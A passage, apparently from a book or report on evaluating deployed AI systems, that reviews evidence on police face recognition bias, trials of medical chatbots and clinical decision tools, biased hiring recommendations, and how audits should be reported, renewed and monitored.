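NIST scientist Patrick Grother concludes in *Face Recognition* (2026) that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph isn't too old, and the photograph being searched is genuine and of reasonable quality. Twins and some other cases are exceptions. As a demonstration, he put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people. Leading algorithms found it from later photographs, including one in profile.

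IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million. The announcement gives no error rates, so a police force can't tell from it how many wrong names to expect. An older report by ID Tech Wire gives one leading algorithm's miss rate as 0.11%, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery gave a false match.

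These averages can hide large differences between groups. In its test of demographic effects, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the gallery give a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so gaps this large are avoidable.

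Critics object that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it doesn't have photographs with every kind of flaw, but points out that false matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. Poor photographs mainly cause misses, and their effect on false matches depends on the algorithm.

### The test of Britain's police database

British police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database holds about 19 million custody photographs. In December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's independent test of the database's search software.

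The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images, mostly police custody photographs, with equal numbers from six combinations of sex and ethnicity. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of them.

It then removed each volunteer's picture from the gallery and ran 3,914 searches in which any match would be false. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

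| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very imprecise because the white rate of 0.04% reflects about one false match. The rate for Black women is also uncertain because it comes from repeated searches for 60 women. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%, but even the low end is far above the 0.4% rate for Black men.

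A strict threshold removes the false matches but creates a different disparity. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A missed match may benefit a guilty person but can also leave a victim's case unsolved.

The real database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery. If the simple formula held, the false match rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19%. This estimate is rough, because the database has a different mix of people and the software may not follow the formula. The laboratory's photographs were also much better than a typical still from a security camera. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the software treats groups differently, but it doesn't give strong evidence of how often police searches return the wrong person.

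The results also depend on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted the searches to match arrest figures, those shares became 9% and 29%. Black women were still heavily over-represented, since they accounted for only about 1% of the arrests. Part of this over-representation comes from the test gallery, which had as many Black women as white men.

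### The official response

The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to return wrong candidates from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

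The government's main defence is that the police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at the pictures and seek other evidence. These checks should catch many mistakes, but the laboratory did not test how many. The officer's task is hard because he or she has to choose among faces that the software picked for their similarity.

The Home Office also bought a new algorithm and planned to try it in police work in early 2026. In independent tests, the algorithm showed no significant differences between groups at some settings. The police reissued their guidance, and ministers asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Better software had been available for some time. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the version in use dated from 2020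 and that its developer had updated it several times since.

The delay in disclosing the bias was harder to defend. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known for more than a year. It also found that police forces had successfully argued against a measure to address the bias because it produced fewer potential suspects. Some of the leads lost under that measure would have been false.

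### How an accurate algorithm can lead to a wrongful arrest

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had compared a poor-quality still from the shop's security video with a database that included driving-licence photographs, and had returned his among the results. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person then picked him out of a photo line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The American Civil Liberties Union helped represent him in a lawsuit against the city.

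This case is consistent with a 99.9% success rate in a laboratory, because that rate applies to good photographs of people who are in the gallery. If the thief isn't in the gallery, the software can only return people who look like him. Poor images make this worse. Grother shows that when the probe image is only 32 pixels by 24, an algorithm can give two strangers a high similarity score. Shortly before the arrest, NIST (2019) warned that for at least 5% of images, scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones.

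Even with good images, many matches can be wrong if few of the people in the probes are in the gallery. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches at the British test's threshold of 0.80, and 100 of the people they search for are in the gallery. The software finds 99 of them and gives a false match in about 24 of the other 900 searches, so about one match in five is wrong. If all 1,000 probes showed Black women, the software would give about 89 false matches, and nearly half of its matches would be wrong.

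The line-up added little evidence, because it wasn't independent of the search. The software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, so someone comparing him with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer make an arrest based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Phone records or stolen goods would be much better corroboration, because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

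A police force could test its whole facial recognition process with stills from solved cases in which DNA or other evidence had identified the culprit. It would search its full database, removing the culprit's pictures for half the searches, and have its usual operators review the candidates without knowing whether the pictures had been removed. The force could then count how often an innocent person's name would reach an investigator and compare the rates between demographic groups.

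NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. For the British software, that could mean a threshold of at least 0.90. At 0.90, the software missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the gallery, so a police force might do better to replace the algorithm.

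## Measuring what people do with the system and what follows

Local validation measures how often a system's output is right, but patients, clinicians and recruiters may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. To find out whether the system helps them, a tester has to compare people who use it with similar people who don't.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a comparison in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults to imagine being the patient, choose one of five levels of care, and name the conditions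 they had considered.

Some participants, chosen at random, had to consult one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

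| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The two did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all answers to that question were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

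The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about the level of care has a single right answer, and on it the models averaged 56%, only about 12 points above their users. The level of care also matters more to a patient, who can get to hospital in time without knowing the name of the illness.

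The participants were not ill, so they learned their symptoms from a page of text. Someone in pain might describe the pain better, or might be too frightened to read a long reply. The comparison with the control group is still fair, because both groups had the same limitation.

### Where the right answer got lost

Performance dropped first in the conversations, where the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later.

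One detail can change the advice a user gets. In one pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

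The second loss came after the chatbot replied. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then put in their final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The users were not solely to blame, since a list that mixes one right answer with several wrong ones gives a layperson little basis for choosing.

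People's opinions of the chatbot were a poor guide to its value. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at identifying the illness.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. From MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, they picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, so it can't test whether a chatbot obtains those facts from a patient. It also doesn't test whether the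 chatbot explains its answer clearly.

Many developers use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this, using GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. They also failed to name a relevant condition in different scenarios from real people, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find out which illnesses the system needed to handle better.

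The three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. They may also be better at asking questions, but that needs testing with people. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence from July 2026 in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They sent vague opening messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In nine of 12 conversations, the model gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked at first about chronic illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection.

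A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the nine to zero. Even then, only one of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about illness or medicines. Hua and colleagues used scripted and simulated patients and only four scenarios, so their study was not a repeat of the British trial. Still, a hospital could check in an afternoon whether a model gives advice before asking questions.

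### Dividing up the gap

Raman and colleagues, whose reanalysis of the British trial came up earlier, write the difference between a system's performance in use, *R*_D, and on a benchmark, *R*_B, as a sum:

*R*_D − *R*_B = Σ Γ_*a*.

Each Γ_*a* is the change that results from dropping one of the benchmark's assumptions, *a*. They dropped them in this order:

| Test | Relevant condition named | Change |
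|---|---|---|
| Doctor's full description, one message | 95% | |
| Patient's own words, one message | 83% | −12 |
| Patient's own words, conversation | 64% | −19 |
| What the user finally answered | 34% | −30 |

Raman and colleagues call the first two "task assumptions" because a tester can check them from conversations alone. The last is an "outcome assumption", which a tester can check only by observing what people do.

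The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a conversation based on the doctor's description had scored 80%. If the switch to conversation came first, it would then account for 15 of the 31 points lost and the patient's wording for 16, instead of 19 and 12.

The conclusion that a better benchmark could reveal about half the gap also depends on counting the users' decisions last. Users included about 53% of the right answers from the conversations in their final answers (34 out of 64). If they had kept the same share of right answers from a chatbot that named a relevant condition 95% of the time, they would have scored about 50%. Counting those decisions first therefore attributes 45 of the 61 points to them. On this assumption, fixing everything a benchmark can detect would raise the users' score from 34% to only about 50%.

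The 64% figure is also slightly lower than Bean and colleagues' own counts for the three models, though the difference is too small to change the argument.

### Testing in stages

Raman and colleagues propose a sequence of tests that starts with the cheapest. A hospital considering a triage chatbot would first read a "BenchmarkCard", a document in which the benchmark's makers state who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the relevant facts, and whether the test treats the system's answer as the final decision. The hospital would note where its patients differ, then collect a sample of their real messages and conversations and measure how far accuracy falls. If the fall was large, the developer would have to improve the chatbot before testing continued.

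The hospital would wait until then to study what patients do. It would rank the remaining assumptions by how much harm they could cause and how little evidence it had about them, and test the most important in an experiment with patients. If nearly everyone followed the chatbot's advice on where to go, the quality of that advice would be a reasonable guide to the result. If many didn't, the hospital could add a reminder or a call from a nurse, and test again.

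This order saves money because the hospital doesn't pay for an expensive trial of a chatbot that can't interpret patients' messages. But nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions, and the hospital has to decide for itself how large a loss is acceptable.

The method also measures how far a system falls short of its benchmark score, but this doesn't show whether the system helps. If a chatbot scores 95% on a benchmark and its users score 60%, the gap is large, but the chatbot is still worth having if people without it score 45%. In the British trial, the more important finding came from the control group.

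### A second opinion for health workers in Nigeria

Clinicians might make better use of AI advice than the public. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each of 660 visits, one of 21 community health workers, who have three years' training, examined a patient and drafted a plan for tests and treatment. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

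The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33% in response to the model's advice. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw much less benefit. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice lowered that share by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often, by 2.5 points, but included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

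Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to judge the written notes for 59 of the patients. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The on-site physicians saw a fall of only four points for the same patients, again compatible with chance. The researchers had picked these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or seen a large change between the two versions, so the figures don't apply to the whole group. The two sets of reviewers can still be compared, because both judged the same plans.

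Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model prompted than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on opinion. The researchers offered an anaemia blood test to every adult with suggestive symptoms and found 49 abnormal results. The health workers had originally planned a test in only four of those cases. After the model's advice, they ordered 27 more anaemia tests and found one more case. The advice also led to 15 more urine tests, which found one more infection, and to fewer unnecessary malaria tests.

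The physicians missed 45 of the 49 anaemia cases too, so their plans are an imperfect standard. The study also can't show whether patients would have recovered faster, because no patient received treatment based on either version of the health worker's plan. The findings are still a strong reason not to rely on reviewers who see only the notes, since notes can improve while the decisions in them stay about as good as before.

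### A trial with patients' outcomes in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to patients. They enrolled 9,691 people at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool that used GPT-4o and 51 to work as usual. The tool read the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions.

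A treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which officers had used the tool decided which cases counted as failures. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

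The two results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If officers with the tool happened to work more often at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure takes account of the clinic and the officer. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

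| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic with more failures. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, although each was very imprecise.

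The adjusted figure therefore deserves more weight, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues put the range at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a benefit that large now looks unlikely. A trial would need more than 30,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% under similar assumptions.

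The trial provides even less evidence about rare harms. According to the paper, the trial was too small to establish that care with the tool was as safe as care without it. The abstract does describe the tool as safe, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to it.

As in Nigeria, the written records improved. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave officers with the tool higher ratings for their diagnoses, treatment plans and notes, with odds ratios of about 1.7. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of these ratings may reflect GPT-4o's writing. The use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

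The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement. Two authors hold stock options in the company that runs the clinics. OpenAI gave that company computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

### A trial that supported use

The strongest evidence for a medical AI system comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this practice with AI-supported screening. The software scored each scan for risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists based on that score, and marked suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were screened with AI and 52,872 without.

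The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Many of these are cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

That is 12% lower, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed only to show non-inferiority, which means that the data rule out the new method being worse than the old one by more than an acceptable margin set in advance. The AI method met that standard. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nevertheless listed as a key finding that AI "reduced interval cancers", while quoting Gommers's statement that the trial was not large enough to show superiority.

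Sensitivity improved from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms did not increase. Earlier results from the trial had also shown that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 interval cancers appeared before the next appointment with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Some might never have caused any trouble, and if so, those women had treatment they didn't need. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish these two groups.

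A screening service can rely on this result more than on an accuracy score because the trial compared the whole procedure, including the radiologists, with what the service would otherwise do. Where radiologists are scarce, the system is worth adopting if it misses no more cancers than two radiologists do and saves almost half their reading time, even if it doesn't find more cancers. The benefit may not extend to other radiology tasks. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and worse than the AI alone.

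### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Employers often say that a person checks their hiring software's recommendations. In one survey, 80% of organisations using such software said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to Kyra Wilson in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. In the study, 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men had résumés of similar quality, and the fifth candidate lacked the qualifications. Participants saw no AI recommendations, neutral ones, or ones that favoured one racial group to a moderate or extreme degree. The researchers simulated the recommendations and took the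 moderate level of bias from tests of real models.

With no AI or neutral AI, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype by 13%.

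Anyone who ruled out the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. If the favoured group gets the extra place 90% of the time, its members have a 95% chance of an interview, compared with 55% for the other group. The impact ratio is 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold, even though a person made every decision.

The design probably makes people look more suggestible than they are at work. The four qualified candidates were so alike that the recommendation was almost the only reason to prefer one, and people lost nothing by following it. A recruiter with a clearly stronger candidate might ignore bad advice. But many real shortlists contain applicants who are hard to separate, and a biased recommendation could then decide who gets an interview. Wilson and colleagues included only men, so the experiment provides no evidence about women.

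### How to measure reliance on advice

An auditor can learn little from the share of recommendations that people follow alone, because a high share is good if the advice is good but dangerous if it is bad. The auditor needs to know both how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. People's judgement adds more when the gap between these two rates is wider.

In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would move a plan closer to the physician's or further from it. From their counts, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would move a plan closer and 34% of those that would move it further away. The workers did not follow all the advice, but they could hardly tell which of it to reject.

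The Kenyan officers, by contrast, often did not follow advice that physicians considered sound. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet the officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Most judges in the bail study described earlier likewise did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

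A hospital or employer can measure both figures before it relies on human review. It could take old cases with known answers, add the system's recommendations, replace some of them with plausible mistakes, and ask staff to decide each case under normal time pressure. A second group should decide the same cases without recommendations. If staff who see the recommendations accept most of the planted mistakes, the organisation can't rely on them to catch errors, and the error rates of the system alone are the ones that matter.

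## Reporting the findings and keeping them current

Hospital managers, recruiters and judges read an auditor's report but rarely see the tests, so the auditor has to explain in the report what the result covers and when readers should stop relying on it.

### What an audit report should contain

Medical researchers already have a standard for this kind of reporting. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies that develop or test language models in health care. The table compares its checklist with what an audit's readers need.

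| | What the reader of an audit needs | What TRIPOD-LLM covers |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, product and settings tested | Model name, version and last training date |
| Scope | The organisation, users and task | Target population and intended use |
| Criteria | The pass mark, who set it and when | Metrics chosen in advance, but no pass mark |
| Access | What the auditor saw and what the company refused | Nothing |
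| Data | Where the cases came from and how many were separate | Sources, dates and missing data |
| Methods | Prompts, graders and scoring rules | Prompts, settings and assessors' qualifications |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals that allow for related cases | A discussion of statistical uncertainty |
| Failures | A count of each serious error, with examples | Presence and type of errors, for some tasks |
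| Untested matters | What the auditor left out, and why | Limitations |
| Conflicts of interest | Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could edit the report | Funding, the funder's role and authors' interests |
| Date | When the tests ran, and what would end the conclusion | When the tests ran, for closed models |

TRIPOD-LLM suits researchers, who often test a model that anyone can use. An auditor depends on what the company provides, so the audit report has to state whether the auditor omitted a test for lack of time or because the company prevented it.

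*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for evaluation reports that includes the evaluators' access and what would make the findings obsolete. Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on advanced AI models, some by developers and some by outsiders. Seven specified the evaluators' access and resources, and three described how the organisation selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None explained what would make its findings obsolete. They scored only disclosure, so a report could score well even if the test it described was poor.

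Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published by the end of 2024. Only 28% gave the exact model version, 36% the date of access and 41% the full prompts. Reporting did not improve after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist first appeared online in July 2024, and the share with full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is a weak test of the checklist, because many of the later papers were probably written before it came out. But *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a more recent review of eight studies, found none with full prompts and only one that cited TRIPOD-LLM.

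*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* is a good example of reporting. It follows TRIPOD-LLM and gives the exact dates of its tests. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. The interval would have run from only about 4% to 8% if the 415 trials had been independent, but the researchers gave every chatbot the same 28 vignettes. Five more emergency trials produced no usable answer, and counting them all as failures would raise the rate to 6.7%. The paper also discloses that Microsoft, which employs two of the researchers, paid for the clinicians' ratings. This matters because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models were among those tested.

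### How many clean cases rule out a rare harm

A report that found no failures also needs an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

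*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

An auditor who tests 300 cases and finds no failures can rule out failure rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases if none fail, and more if any do.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |

The auditor has to set the number of cases in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until the bound falls below the limit will pass too many bad systems.

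The cases also have to be independent. As in the ChatGPT Health test, variants of one emergency don't count as separate cases. If an auditor sends 100 variants of each of 30 emergencies and sees no failures, the cautious choice is to count 30 cases, which gives a bound of about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would give.

If a hospital's chatbot handles 20,000 emergencies a year and fails in 1 of every 1,000, it will give 20 dangerous replies a year. Few auditors can afford to have doctors write 3,000 different test emergencies, so some rare harms will be discovered only after launch.

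### Correcting an overstated conclusion

Suppose an auditor sends a triage chatbot 300 different emergencies and it gets them all right. The developer would like the report to conclude:

> "Independent testing proves that the chatbot never misses an emergency."

The evidence supports something narrower:

> "Between 2 and 13 March we sent version 4.2 of the chatbot, with this hospital's settings, 300 different emergencies, written in English. It advised emergency care every time. For emergencies like these, the 95% upper bound on its under-triage rate is 1%, below the hospital's limit of 5%. We did not test conversations with patients, other languages or emergencies in children. The developer paid for the audit and could correct factual errors in our draft, but could not change our conclusion. That conclusion no longer holds if the model, its instructions or the patients it serves change."

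The second version is still good news for the developer. It also shows which tests the hospital has yet to run, starting with one that involves patients.

### Why findings expire

Developers replace models, sometimes without changing the product's name. The psychiatric triage researchers ran their main tests in March 2026 and in August tried to repeat some that had failed for technical reasons. They could not repeat six because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used.

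A deployer can change the results without modifying the model. If a hospital instructs its chatbot to keep answers short, the chatbot may leave out the sentence that tells patients when to call an ambulance. An employer that raises its cut-off score may create a disparity that the old cut-off did not.

The people an AI system assesses can also change. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), New York City's child-welfare agency updated a model that predicts severe harm to children. More families were entering a support programme that the model did not cover, and changes in policy and practice had helped make its training data outdated.

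Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that users also adapt to a system. Job applicants learn which words a ranking tool scores highly, and nurses who have seen too many false alarms stop reading the alerts. Even if the software is identical to the version that passed its audit, the results will be different.

Not every change calls for a complete new audit. A deployer can agree with the auditor beforehand which changes trigger which tests.

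| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces or retrains the model | All the original cases, plus new ones |
| Someone changes the instructions, filters or cut-off | Error rates and group disparities at the new settings |
| The system reaches a new site, language or group of people | Accuracy on a local sample of those people |
| Staff use it differently, for example without a nurse's review | What people do with the output |
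| A serious incident or a monitoring alarm | The suspected fault, and similar cases |
| A year passes with no known change | A fresh random sample, in case something changed unnoticed |

Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and review model releases and incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Once the field agrees on what counts as a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade a certificate after one. If every small repair cancelled the certificate, developers would have a reason to put off repairs.

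### Changes to medical devices that regulators approve in advance

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, is one answer to this problem for medical devices in the United States. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

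The FDA's guidance for AI devices recommends that a manufacturer's plan for future changes describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. It could commit to releasing the new version only if, on test images not used in training, sensitivity stays above 90% and specificity does not fall. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use. Extending the software from adults to children would normally fall outside such a plan and need a new application.

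The approach requires the manufacturer to set its pass mark before it sees the results, as a good auditor would. But an update can meet the plan's criteria on the manufacturer's images and still do worse at a given hospital. The hospital should ask for notice of each update and test it on its own cases before switching. The rules don't cover software that isn't a medical device, such as a hiring tool.

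### Monitoring between audits

Triggers work only if somebody notices that something has changed. A hospital with a triage chatbot could monitor it in seven steps.

1. **Keep logs.** The hospital records each conversation, the advice, the time, the software version and the settings, with safeguards for patients' privacy.
2. **Send a random sample to experts.** If doctors read 300 of a month's 10,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice, there could still be up to about 100 dangerous replies that month. The doctors can find more mistakes by also reading extra conversations in which the chatbot advised staying at home, but they have to keep the two samples separate when estimating the overall rate.
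3. **Add outcomes as they arrive.** A week later, the hospital checks which patients came to the emergency department or were admitted. It will miss patients who went elsewhere.
4. **Check subgroups.** It compares error rates by age, sex, language and other relevant traits, pooling several months if the numbers are small.
5. **Set drift alarms.** If the chatbot normally sends 5% of 2,000 weekly users to the emergency department, chance alone will keep the number between about 71 and 129 in nearly every week. A figure outside that range is a reason to investigate. The cause may be a model update, a broken data feed or an outbreak of flu.
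6. **Collect incident reports.** Patients and staff need an easy way to report bad advice, and somebody has to read the reports. As with New York's hiring law, a lack of complaints proves little.
7. **Give someone authority to suspend the system.** The hospital names that person, decides in advance what would justify suspension, and keeps a substitute ready, such as a nurse phone line.

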